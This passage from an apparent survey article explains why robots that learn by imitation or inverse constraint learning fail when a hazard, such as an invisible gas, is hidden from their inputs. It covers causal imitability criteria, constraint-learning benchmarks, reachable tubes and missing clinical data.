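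An engineer who already has a list of hazards and rough weights could use the teaching risk to decide which hazard most needs a sensor. The method cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the list. It also does not help when experts follow an inherited rule whose reason nobody remembers.

*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, shows that how much a learner earns can depend heavily on whether the teacher knows the learner's limits, such as a refusal to go near certain objects. In the study's grids, a learner without such limits earned about 8 with any competent teacher. Learners whose limits kept them away from the most valuable items earned 0.01 or less with a teacher who ignored those limits. With a teacher who knew the limits and demonstrated a different route, the least restricted of these learners earned 7.20 and the most restricted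 earned 1.30.

Tschiatschek and colleagues note that a teacher who does not know the learner's limits, and gets no feedback, can generally do no better than one who ignores them. A teacher who watched what the learner did after each lesson and adjusted the next one soon did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the limits. With a hidden hazard, though, getting this feedback could mean letting the robot drive into gas, so the teacher would need a simulation or some other safe substitute.

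### Hard constraints and reliable proxies

The theorems cover only rewards that are linear in the features, and a hard constraint has no finite weight. If progress has a weight of 1 and gas has a weight of −10, the risk after rescaling is 0.995, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. The bound then guarantees little except that the gap cannot exceed the full range of possible behaviour.

The teaching risk also does not depend on how well the visible features predict the hidden ones. For the painted tile in the earlier calculation, the risk is the same whether gas is present on every trip or on one in ten. If paint and gas always occurred together, a robot that matched the worker's time on paint would also match the worker's exposure to gas, yet the bound would still allow a large gap. This is an advantage for an owner who plans to move the robot, because a proxy that happens to work at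 the first site does not lower the risk.

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an average-case measure that does account for proxies. The paper splits the imitation loss into a fitting error, which training can reduce, and an "observation residual", which remains whenever situations that require different actions look identical to the learner. If a proxy always accompanies the hazard, the residual is zero. But the residual is an average over the training examples, so it can be zero at one site and large at another.

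Their experiments use AI models that answer questions about images. The teacher is a copy of the same model that receives an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, while the learner gets the whole picture. Learners trained with four earlier methods to imitate such a teacher agreed with false claims 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. Some used their zoom tool on as few as 7% of questions, while the original model always used it. They had copied the teacher's confidence without seeing the enlarged detail, and the teacher never had to demonstrate zooming in because it was given the crop. Rewarding the learner for zooming in on the right region raised average accuracy by 3 to 5 points over one of the earlier methods. This remedy works because the detail is already in the learner's image. Zooming in on a camera image will not reveal hydrogen sulfide, because the gas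 is invisible.

A learner can sometimes recover hidden information from the recorded history. The method of Shao and colleagues uses this history to estimate what the expert knew. Their bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length and includes a term for what the history leaves unknown. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, this term disappears when the history contains all the information about the expert's private knowledge. The factory robot's history would help only if it records something that responds to the gas, such as the movements of people nearby.

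### Teachers that adapt and people who name the hazard

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a safer demonstration to neural networks, without assuming linear rewards. The paper uses a simulated maze with a path through lava, and only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. A teacher trained only to reach the goal takes the path, and learners that copy it fail. The researchers therefore penalise the teacher wherever the learner cannot predict its action. With this penalty, the teacher walks around the whole maze, and the learner reaches the goal in every test run.

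They also trained a simulated drone to fly around pillars. The teachers succeeded on more than 98% of flights, but learners trained by two standard imitation methods succeeded on 5% and 8%. With the new method, the teacher turned the camera towards the direction of flight so that the learner could see the pillars, and the learner's success rate rose to 46%. A version in which the learner had no influence on the teacher reached 38%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method.

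Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the teacher to information that the learner can also obtain. In one of their grids, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the learner sees only the three in front. Direct copying succeeded 12% of the time, the method of Messikommer and colleagues 74%, and the *RAIL* method 100%. Trial and error without a teacher also reached 100%, since the learner could turn around to see the other cells. Mammadov and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the learner can reproduce everything the teacher does.

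Both methods train the teacher by trial and error in a simulator, so they can teach a robot about gas only if someone knows to include gas in the simulation. What the robot learns to avoid also depends on the location of the simulated gas. If it collects only under gratings, even a teacher restricted to the robot's cameras can do well by avoiding gratings, and the robot will again learn a rule about gratings.

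*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that lets people supply missing features in words. A person watching a robot's planned route might object, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds a feature for the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics, and drops features that no longer matter. The method was tested in simulated navigation against an older one that could only add features. When the only problem was a missing feature, both scored 1.00, the best possible score. When the robot also had to drop an irrelevant feature, the new method still scored 1.00, but the older one scored 0.59.

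The method assumes that the person notices the error and can describe it. The language model writes each new feature as code, which has to work from what the robot already records, so telling the robot to stay out of gas would do little without a gas reading or a map of where the gas collects.

Robots can also ask for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes how a robot can find features that the demonstrations barely exercised and request new demonstrations about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct a person's attention when the robot asks which behaviour they prefer. That paper assumes the robot starts with a set of candidate features, so the robot could ask about a grating it had rarely seen anyone approach, but not about a gas missing from the set.

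## When copying still works despite a hidden cause

Teaching risk depends on the reward and the learner's features, not on what the demonstrator reacts to. But a learner can sometimes match a demonstrator exactly without observing the hazard, depending on which variables influence which others.

### Causal diagrams and imitability

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows, each pointing from one variable to another that it directly influences. The factory example needs four variables: the hazard, the proxy, the action X and the outcome Y, such as whether the walker breathes gas. The learner's records contain the proxy and the action but, like most imitation data, not the outcome.

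In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang and colleagues write do(π) for replacing the demonstrator with a learner that follows policy π while everything else stays the same. They call the outcome imitable if the learner can compute, from the records alone, a policy for which

P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

in every environment that fits the diagram. In other words, good and bad outcomes are as frequent for the learner as they were for the demonstrator. The definition covers every such environment because the learner cannot tell which one it is in. It requires only that the learner do as well as the demonstrator, so a faithful copy of a careless worker counts as a success.

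Their test for imitability is the π-backdoor criterion. It requires a set Z of recorded variables, none of them affected by the action, such that

Y ⊥ X | Z in the diagram without the arrows that leave X.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Removing the arrows that leave X takes away the action's own effect, so any remaining link between X and Y comes from shared causes. Z must block every path that carries such a link. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outcome is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The learner then only has to take each action in each situation z as often as the demonstrator did, so π(x | z) = P(x | z).

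### Three factory floors

Suppose the worker cannot smell the gas and walks around the tile only because of the yellow paint, which an engineer applied where gas collects:

- hazard → proxy → action → outcome
- hazard → outcome

The only backdoor path runs from the action to the paint, then to the gas, then to the outcome. The robot can see the paint, which is on this path, so copying works. It works even after a move to another plant, because the robot has learned the worker's actual decision rule. In a plant where gas collects in unpainted dips, the robot and the worker would walk into the gas equally often.

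Copying also works if the hazard does harm only through the proxy. Suppose an overhead pipe sometimes leaks. The worker hears the leak and walks around the spot, while the robot hears nothing but sees the puddle. If the only danger is slipping in the puddle, the diagram is:

- hazard → action → outcome
- hazard → proxy → outcome

The puddle blocks the backdoor path. The worker may sometimes miss a quiet leak and step in the water, and the robot will step in puddles equally often, with the same chance of slipping.

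Now suppose the worker can smell the gas, and the paint only marks where it tends to collect:

- hazard → proxy
- hazard → action → outcome
- hazard → outcome

The path from the action back to the gas and on to the outcome contains no recorded variable, so the criterion fails. This is why the robot in the earlier painted-tile example met gas on 2.7% of trips when it matched the worker's 3% crossing rate, although the worker never met any.

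The robot could avoid those exposures by never crossing, but it cannot tell from the action records alone that the tile is the dangerous place. Suppose gas never collects over the tile but drifts across the detour on 3% of trips, and the worker crosses the tile on those trips and no others. The cameras would record the same crossing rate, and the same diagram would apply, but a robot that never crossed would meet gas on 3% of trips. No policy avoids all exposure in both environments. Zhang and colleagues use pairs of environments like these to show that an outcome is not imitable.

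Inverse constraint learning can reject the second environment if its nominal reward favours the route that crosses the tile. If that reward is correct, the method can therefore find a safe rule where pure copying cannot.

### Which variables the learner should use

Zhang and colleagues' main example uses drone footage of highway traffic, which shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a small model with yes-or-no variables, the driver always responds correctly to the light ahead and earns the maximum reward of 1. Given only what the drone records, the driver's actions look random, with even odds. A learner that reproduces those odds perfectly earns 0.5, and more footage would not help.

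A hidden cause does less harm if the learner can infer it from what it observes. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* returns to the driver who reacts to car horns that the learner cannot hear. In its model, the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. A learner with cameras on all sides can work out when the driver would have heard a horn and imitate the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, every policy the learner could follow earns 0.5, while the driver earns 1. Similarly, a robot without a gas sensor could still copy the worker if it recorded everything that determines where the gas is, such as valve positions and the state of the fans.

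Recording more variables can also make imitation worse. In a simulation based partly on real highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues let the learner see whether a car in the left lane was braking. Both the tail light ahead and the weather influenced this braking. The learner could not see the weather, which also affected the reward. Once the learner takes the braking into account, the light and the weather become informative about each other, because if the light does not explain the braking, bad weather probably does. This opens a previously closed path between action and outcome. The distance between the learner's and the driver's reward distributions, where 0 means identical, was 0.0018 when the learner used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 when it also used the left car's braking.

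When the criterion fails, imitation is sometimes still possible, depending on the numbers in the records. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. The learner then chooses a policy that makes the surrogate take each value as often as it did for the demonstrator. This requires working out from the records how a new policy would change the surrogate, which is not always possible. In a test where one of the variables was an image of a handwritten digit, the method's reward distribution was within 0.0634 of the demonstrator's, compared with 0.19 for simple copying.

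### Sequences of decisions

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* extends the criterion to tasks with several decisions. The extended criterion checks the actions from last to first. After checking each action, it replaces the demonstrator's rule for that action with the learner's and uses the altered diagram to check the action before it. The order matters because a later action can make an earlier mistake harmless.

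Suppose the worker hears the pipe leaking, enters by the east door and takes the aisle that starts there. The robot cannot hear the leak, so it picks a door without knowing which is better. By the time it has to choose an aisle, it can see the puddle on its camera. If both doors lead to every aisle and the puddle is the only danger, the robot can choose its aisle based on the puddle alone, whichever door it used. If the puddle came into view only after the robot had chosen an aisle, the task would not be imitable.

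The extended criterion is also necessary and sufficient, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm for checking it. The researchers tested the method on 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where a later action could repair an earlier one, the method's average gap from the expert's reward was 0.04%, compared with 0.26% and 0.27% for two common ways of choosing variables. In a diagram where imitation was impossible, the method reported that it was impossible, while the common approaches produced policies with a gap of 0.19%. All these gaps are small, probably because hidden causes have little influence in most randomly drawn models. The large failures, where reward falls from 1 to 0.5, come from models the researchers built to show the worst case.

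Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, applied the criterion to much longer tasks. Checking a 2,000-step task took more than four hours, so they check a short window of recent steps and reuse the result throughout. This is valid if the influence of hidden causes fades within the window. Their main test is a simulated four-legged "ant" robot walking through a maze in wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, while the learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns during training but has no effect on where the ant goes.

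Four standard methods that used the compass never reached the goal once the wind changed. Versions of the same methods that ignored the compass succeeded on 74% to 91% of runs in a medium maze, compared with 88% for the expert. In a large maze, they succeeded on 7% to 59%, compared with 56% for the expert. During training, when the wind was the same as it had been for the expert, the versions with the compass did about as well as those without it, and sometimes better, so an ordinary test at the original site would not have revealed the problem.

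The harm from a misleading proxy depends on how misleading it is. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the compass disturbance to 15% of its full strength, three of the four standard methods recovered to about 80% success in the medium maze. At 50%, two of them failed completely.

The ant could do without the compass because its position and joint angles contained most of the information it needed, although they did not meet the formal criterion. The factory robot, by contrast, would have no other sign of gas if it ignored the paint.

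### Inferring rewards instead of copying

When the records are complete, a learner can avoid these problems very well by inferring what the expert wants and planning for itself. In *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an example in which a driver who acts at random earns an average reward of 0.5, while a learner that infers the reward earns 1.

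Adding a horn that only the driver hears, and wind that affects both the traffic and the reward, removes the advantage. The driver responds to the horn and always earns 1, so every recorded action succeeded in every situation where it appears. The learner concludes that all actions are equally good and earns 0.5. Inverse constraint learning also explains behaviour with recorded variables, so it can make the same kind of error.

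Ruan and colleagues choose the policy whose worst possible shortfall from the expert is smallest across all environments that fit both the diagram and the data. To make this computable, the learner generally has to drop any variable that the backdoor criterion does not need. In their simulation of a two-step task, the method beat the expert, copying with the right variables matched the expert, and the standard methods did worse. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same ordering. The gain over the expert came from extra information about the form of the reward. In the highway simulation, for example, this information was that the expected reward was monotone, meaning it changed in only one direction as its inputs increased.

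### Hazards that matter only in some situations

A demonstrator may react to a hidden variable only in some situations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver who adjusts speed to the speed limit, the weather and the traffic. If the data omit the speed limit, a learner will average over roads with different limits and may crash on a winding one. In heavy traffic, though, the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so the learner can copy it safely.

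Context-specific independence means that one variable stops influencing another when a third takes a certain value. Jamshidi and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each context and apply the backdoor criterion to each. The whole task is imitable only if every context is, so a driving task that is imitable in heavy traffic but not on an empty road is not imitable overall. But the analysis still shows in which contexts the learner can be trusted. If strong fans kept a factory hall free of gas, for instance, the robot could copy the worker whenever it saw the fans running and wait for help when they were off.

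The number of contexts can grow exponentially. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding imitability with this extra information is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in all cases. But in randomly generated diagrams, knowing how just three variables switched off other influences clearly increased the share of imitable tasks. They also simulated a company that sets prices in response to hidden demand, except in a recession. The expert earned 1.367, compared with 1.358 for their method and about 1.19 for two simpler forms of copying.

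### Past states as instruments

The worker who staggers in the fumes poses a different problem, because the recorded swerve was not a decision. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action at time t as

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + n_t

Here s_t is the recorded state, u_t is what only the expert sees, and n_t is a disturbance that nobody sees. The disturbance also affects the states. For example, a gust of wind can push a drone off course and alter its recorded steering at the same time. A learner that copies the record will treat the effect of the gust as part of the pilot's skill.

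A learner can remove the hidden disturbance's influence by using an instrument, a recorded variable that is unrelated to the disturbance, is correlated with the input whose effect the learner wants to know, and affects the result only through that input. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as the instrument because they change ticket prices but have nothing to do with demand. If sales fall when fuel costs push prices up, the learner can infer that higher prices reduce sales.

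In Shao and colleagues' method, the instrument is the recorded history up to k steps earlier. If disturbances k steps apart are unrelated, the current disturbance averages out to zero whatever that earlier history was. The learner therefore looks for a policy π that satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

where h_t is the history up to time t and E is the average. The algorithm has two stages. It first trains a model to predict the next k steps and the expert's action from the earlier history. It then trains the policy on continuations generated by this model, which lack the link between disturbance and action that distorts the real ones.

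Shao and colleagues tested the method in simulations of ticket pricing and three walking robots, with 40 expert recordings of 500 steps for each task. The robots had to match a changing target speed that only the expert could see. The new method earned the most reward in all four tasks. A method that removed the disturbance but ignored the expert's private information did less well, and two that left the disturbance in did little better than chance on ticket prices. The longer the disturbances lasted, the less the learner could infer about the present from earlier history. When they lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, the new method did about as well as the one that ignored the private information.

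The method depends on several assumptions:

- Disturbances k steps apart are independent, and the user knows k or an upper limit for it.
- The disturbance is added to the expert's intended action. It does not, for example, multiply it.
- The earlier history still helps to predict the current one, and it affects the current action in no other way.
- The disturbance does not directly affect the reward.

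The data generally cannot confirm the value of k, although statistical tests of independence offer an indirect check. Shao and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable for some fields, especially healthcare, where hidden causes typically act non-linearly. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) deals with disturbances that last for many steps, which can make past states invalid instruments. Its method first identifies which past states are valid, and it outperformed a baseline in three simulated control tasks.

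An instrumental variable could remove the worker's stagger from the factory records, but it would not help the robot locate the gas. The history helps with that only while it includes the worker's actions. A detour the worker made a minute ago is good evidence of gas now, but when the robot works alone, its own earlier detours are not evidence of gas.

### Where the diagram comes from

Shao and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to recover an expert's policy when hidden variables influence both actions and outcomes. The methods based on diagrams assume that the user has drawn the right arrows, which *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* calls "a fundamental requirement". Tagor and colleagues warn that leaving out a single arrow from a hidden cause to the action can make the learner use the wrong variables, and they list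 learning the diagram from data as an open problem.

In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues address cases where no diagram is available. They use partial identification, which finds the range of answers consistent with the data instead of a single answer. If the range is wide, the user at least knows that the recordings don't settle the question.

In the factory, whether copying is safe depends on which diagram is correct. Recordings made while gas is always over the painted tile cannot show whether the worker follows the paint or smells the gas. The owner could test this by painting a patch of floor known to be free of gas and watching whether the worker walks around it.

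## What simulated constraint-learning experiments test and leave out

Researchers test most inverse constraint learning methods in simulators, where they write the true constraint and can check whether the learner finds it. In all the main experiments below, the learner's inputs included the variable that defines the constraint. The experiments therefore measure how well a learner finds a boundary in variables it already has, which is an easier problem than the factory robot's.

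### Neural networks and simulated robots

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm compares candidate constraints one by one, which is impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that scores every state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). In each round, the learner trains a policy within what the network currently allows, then adjusts the network to raise the scores of the expert's behaviour and lower the scores of its own policy's behaviour. A further term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

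The main tests used a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", both rewarded for covering distance. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade every position more than 3 units behind the origin. The learners matched the experts' performance after training on 10 recordings of an expert cheetah and 45 of an expert ant. The standard simulator provides 17 observations for the cheetah, which don't include its position along the track. These tests added position as an 18th observation, without which the learner could not have expressed the limit.

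The researchers then applied the constraint learned from the ant to two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple "point" robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both performed at expert level. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

These results show only that a rule about position carried over to a different body while the forbidden region stayed in the same place. The ant's 113 inputs include many that a point robot lacks, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the network for the point-robot test on just the ant's two position coordinates, one of which defines the constraint. None of the tests separated a proxy from a hazard or included a counterpart to the lion on the bridge, the example that introduces the method.

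### A benchmark with an answer key

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tasks for comparing such methods. Five tasks limit the position of a simulated robot. In two others, the learner controls one car among traffic recorded on German motorways. The car must stay below 40 m/s in one and at least 20 m from other vehicles in the other.

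Liu and colleagues trained artificial experts on constraints they chose themselves and, for the main tests, kept only the trajectories that respected those constraints. They did not use the real drivers in the recordings as experts because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obeyed, so there would be no correct answer to score against. But researchers can know the correct constraint and still hide the variable it depends on from the learner. For example, deleting the distance readings from the learner's 76 inputs would have turned the second motorway task into a test of a hidden constraint.

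The choice of constraints also depended on which ones the artificial experts could satisfy. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front means a gap of 60 m. An agent trained with that gap as a known constraint often drove off the road to maintain it, so the benchmark uses 20 m.

The learners often failed even with the right variables. Anwar and colleagues' method broke the speed limit on 31% of test runs and the distance limit on 41%. A new method from the benchmark's creators, which learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one, broke them on 24% and 31%. On the robot tasks, the new method's violation rate ranged from 0% for the cheetah to 59% for a swimming robot. These results are from 2022, and newer methods do better, but they show that a learner can fail even when no variable is missing. An experiment on hidden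 hazards would therefore need a comparison group of learners with complete inputs.

The benchmark also includes small grid worlds, where one can draw the inferred constraint next to the true one. Most of the algorithms produced policies that closely matched the expert's but inferred constraints that were very different from the true ones, usually too large. A learner can therefore pass a test of its behaviour with the wrong constraint, even when nothing is hidden from it.

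### Choosing and inventing better evidence

More recent methods get more information from each demonstration. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses where the expert starts and finishes. It keeps a range of plausible constraints and finds the point on their boundaries where it is least certain. It then picks a start and a goal that should make the expert's shortest safe path touch the boundary near that point.

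In simulations of a wheeled vehicle, this method correctly classified at least 99.5% of sampled points as safe or unsafe on three obstacle shapes. With random starts and goals, accuracy was 94.9% to 99.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.2% with chosen starts and goals and 94.2% with random ones. The method also did better on a real robot arm moving around a physical obstacle.

Qiu and colleagues tell the learner in advance which coordinates define the constraint, and the learner asks only about those coordinates. In the factory, such a learner would ask the worker to walk from one side of the grating to the other. The worker would detour again, and the learner would become more certain about the exact edge of the grating but learn nothing about gas.

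The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues treats higher-reward variations on the expert's behaviour as examples of forbidden behaviour. Each variation covers 24 steps, and its predicted reward includes an estimate of the reward after those steps. They prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, each variation must break the constraint at some step.

The proof does not identify which step is a violation, so training raises the average constraint score over all 24 steps. When Zhang and colleagues compared the variations with the true constraints, they found that in every task at least 92% of the variations contained a violation. The share of individual steps that were violations ranged from 75% to 100%, so some harmless steps also counted as evidence of danger.

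In four simulated mazes, the unsafe areas inferred by the new method had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.43, even though it also received recordings that could contain violations. On five robot tasks, the new method produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than that earlier method. For an ant robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps.

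The proof would still hold if the hazard were hidden, but the learner could link the conclusion only to positions along the route. The table shows that none of these experiments tested this situation.

| Experiments | What defines the true constraint | The learner's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, cheetah and ant | Position | 18 or 113 readings, including position |
| Liu and colleagues, robots | Position | 4 to 113 readings, including position |
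| Liu and colleagues, motorway | Speed or distance to other vehicles | 76 readings, including both |
| Qiu and colleagues | Position, or the joint angles of an arm | The same coordinates |
| Zhang and colleagues, mazes | Position | Position and velocity |
| Zhang and colleagues, robots | Forward speed, joint speeds, foot angle or position | 11 to 27 readings, including the one that matters |

### States from which failure is unavoidable

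A learned rule can depend on a variable missing from the learner's data even when the data include the variable that defines the constraint. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of driving through a forest without hitting trees. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states plus every state from which avoiding a tree can no longer be guaranteed, for example because the car is too close and moving too fast. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube rather than the failure set.

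The first part of the proof shows that demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set (the trees) from the tube. Entering the tube leads to a collision, and the tube includes the failure set, so a driver who avoids either one also avoids the other. The best way to drive is therefore the same whichever one the driver is trying to avoid.

The second part follows the algorithm through one round. The learner starts with no constraint and a partly random policy, so it visits every state at least occasionally. It then scores each state s by comparing how often its own policy and the expert visit it:

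c(s) = log(learner's visits to s / expert's visits to s)

The score is infinite inside the tube, because the expert never goes there, and finite everywhere else, provided that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, although demonstrations of many different tasks together cover more states.

The researchers tested the result on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid the same round obstacle. The agile version could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the sluggish one. From about 200 demonstrations of each, the learner inferred a larger forbidden area for the sluggish car, and both areas resembled the tubes the researchers had calculated directly. The car's agility changed the learned rule even though the only inputs were position and heading. The researchers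 suggest that earlier work obscured this effect by using agile robots, which can turn away at the last moment, so that the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

### How brakes get into a rule about walls

An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Delivery carts drive towards a wall. A cart moving at v m/s that can brake at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The carts in the demonstrations have b = 4, so they need 8 m to stop from 8 m/s. Their drivers use the full track but always leave enough room to stop.

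The learner records only a cart's speed, v, and its distance to the wall. It infers that a cart must never be closer to the wall than v²/8. The 8 is twice the carts' braking strength, but the learner has no variable for braking, so the number appears to be a property of the wall.

The owner then installs the rule on other carts. The result depends on whether the software only checks the cart's current state or also plans ahead with an accurate model of the cart's brakes.

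| Braking strength (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop from 8 m/s | Software checks only the present state | Software plans ahead with the true braking strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 m | Slows down twice as early as necessary | Slows down twice as early as necessary |
| 4 | 8 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 2 | 16 m | Hits the wall at 5.7 m/s | Starts braking at 16 m and stops in time |

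The cart with weak brakes crashes in the third column because the rule allows 8 m/s until the wall is 8 m away. Braking from there reduces v² from 64 to 32, so the cart hits the wall at 5.7 m/s. Software that plans ahead brakes sooner because it predicts that the cart would otherwise be unable to avoid forbidden states later.

Qadri and colleagues analyse only planning with the new vehicle's own dynamics, and find that the worst result is excess caution, as long as some safy policy exists. They expect this excess caution even when a rule passes from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one. The cart example suggests that this is too pessimistic. A cart with b = 2 that starts braking at 16 m stays outside the v²/8 limit all the way to the wall, so the inherited rule does not restrict it further. In general, a less agile vehicle must already avoid every state that a more agile one must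 avoid.

The danger returns if the planner also has the wrong braking strength. Worn brake pads, a heavy load or a wet floor could reduce the actual strength from 4 to 2 without changing the recorded speed or distance. The rule and the plan would then both wrongly indicate that 8 m is enough.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With carts of braking strengths 2 and 4, this gives the 8 m limit again, and adding carts with stronger brakes moves the limit closer to the wall. This rule suits a planner that accounts for its own braking strength, but it would be more dangerous in software that checks only the present state, because it allows any state that the best brakes in the fleet could handle. A learner that took braking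 strength as an input could instead infer the full formula from the same mixed fleet.

### When the demonstrator cannot see everything

The factory worker perceives more than the robot, but a demonstrator can also lack information. *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) studies a person walking to a goal through an unfamiliar building. The walker can see in every direction but not through walls. They follow the shortest path that looks clear, then change course as new walls come into view.

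A walker who doesn't know the whole building may enter a dead end or miss a short cut. A learner that assumed the walker did know it would have to infer an obstacle at every missed short cut. Knuth and colleagues therefore tell their learner where the walker gained new information. The learner then searches for arrangements of walls in which each part of the walk was the best plan, given what the walker had seen by then.

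To judge a new path, the learner looks for an arrangement of hazards that leaves the path clear and is consistent with the demonstration. If it finds one, the path is possibly safe. If it proves that none exists, the path is certainly unsafe. If the search ends without doing either, the path is undecided.

In a simulated house, the researchers generated 100 candidate paths in each of 50 runs. On average, the method classified 64 as certainly unsafe, 22 as undecided and 14 as possibly safe. About 5 of those 14 were actually safe. Even the "certainly unsafe" classification depends on assumptions, such as every wall touching a corner of the demonstrated route.

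The walls are in the same floor plan that the learner uses, so this experiment also gives the learner the variable it needs. The extra information about what the demonstrator could see changes the inference. The same idea would help when a worker can no longer smell hydrogen sulfide at high concentrations. A learner that modelled this limit would not treat the worker's crossing as proof of clean air, but it would need a variable for gas.

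### Why a learner can be confident and wrong

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to produce a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The method estimates a range for how acceptable each trajectory is and uses a low value from that range instead of the average. More demonstrations narrow the range, so the learned constraint can be less strict. The method also indicates when there are too few demonstrations to reach both the chosen confidence and a useful level of reward.

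Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues measure the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. The painted tile from the earlier calculation shows why this measure does not reveal a missing variable. Suppose gas is always over the tile, and the learner starts by giving equal probability to two explanations, a ban on paint and no ban. After 20 demonstrations that avoid the tile, the ban is about 1,250 times as probable as no ban, so the learner gives it a probability of 99.9%.

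If the learner also considers a third explanation, a ban on gas, and starts by treating all three as equally likely, the same 20 demonstrations leave paint and gas at almost exactly 50% each. More trips of the same kind would not separate them. The learner was 99.9% confident in a ban on paint because no other explanation it considered could account for the detours.

A higher confidence level would not necessarily make the robot safer in a new plant. It should tighten the rule most for behaviour unlike the demonstrations, but the worker in the first plant crossed bare concrete on every trip, so the learner has plenty of evidence that bare concrete is allowed. If gas collects in a bare concrete pit in the second plant, and the robot's inputs do not distinguish the pit from other concrete, the robot will be confident that it may enter the pit.

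Feature selection discards inputs that do not help explain the expert's behaviour, which can prevent a learner from learning rules about irrelevant details. When the hazard is hidden, though, the proxy is the input that best explains the detours, so feature selection will tend to keep it. Removing an input also cannot lower the teaching risk, because the learner then observes less.

Asking a person to teach a new feature looks more promising because it can add to the learner's description of the world. In feature-expansive reward learning, a person guides a robot from situations where the feature is strong to ones where it is weak, and the robot learns to calculate the feature from its existing inputs. A worker who could smell the gas could lead the factory robot from the worst spots into clean air. The robot would then have a map of where the gas was that day, including places with no grating.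 The map would be more useful than a rule about gratings, but it would not apply to another plant or a new leak.

Someone also has to notice that a feature is missing. A robot can be programmed to ask for help when its current features fail to explain what a person does, much as the drone's confidence fell in the coffee-spill experiment when the walker swerved unexpectedly. But if gas and gratings always occur together, a ban on gratings explains every detour, so the robot will not ask.

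## Hospital and driving records with unrecorded information

Hospital and traffic records leave things out by accident, and nobody has a list of what is missing, whereas in a simulation researchers decide what to hide from the learner. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the reading. A learner that infers rewards from these records will conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly for one patient in four.

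Another explanation fits the records just as well: the doctors are always right, and the deciding measurement is missing. Benac and colleagues point out that which explanation one chooses depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. They trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to make sense.

### The smallest change that explains the decisions

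Their method is called minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning. It gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own adjustment to the reward. It then looks for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal:

minimise Σ ‖z_n‖, subject to Σ mismatch(a_nt, π*(z_n, x_nt)) ≤ ζ

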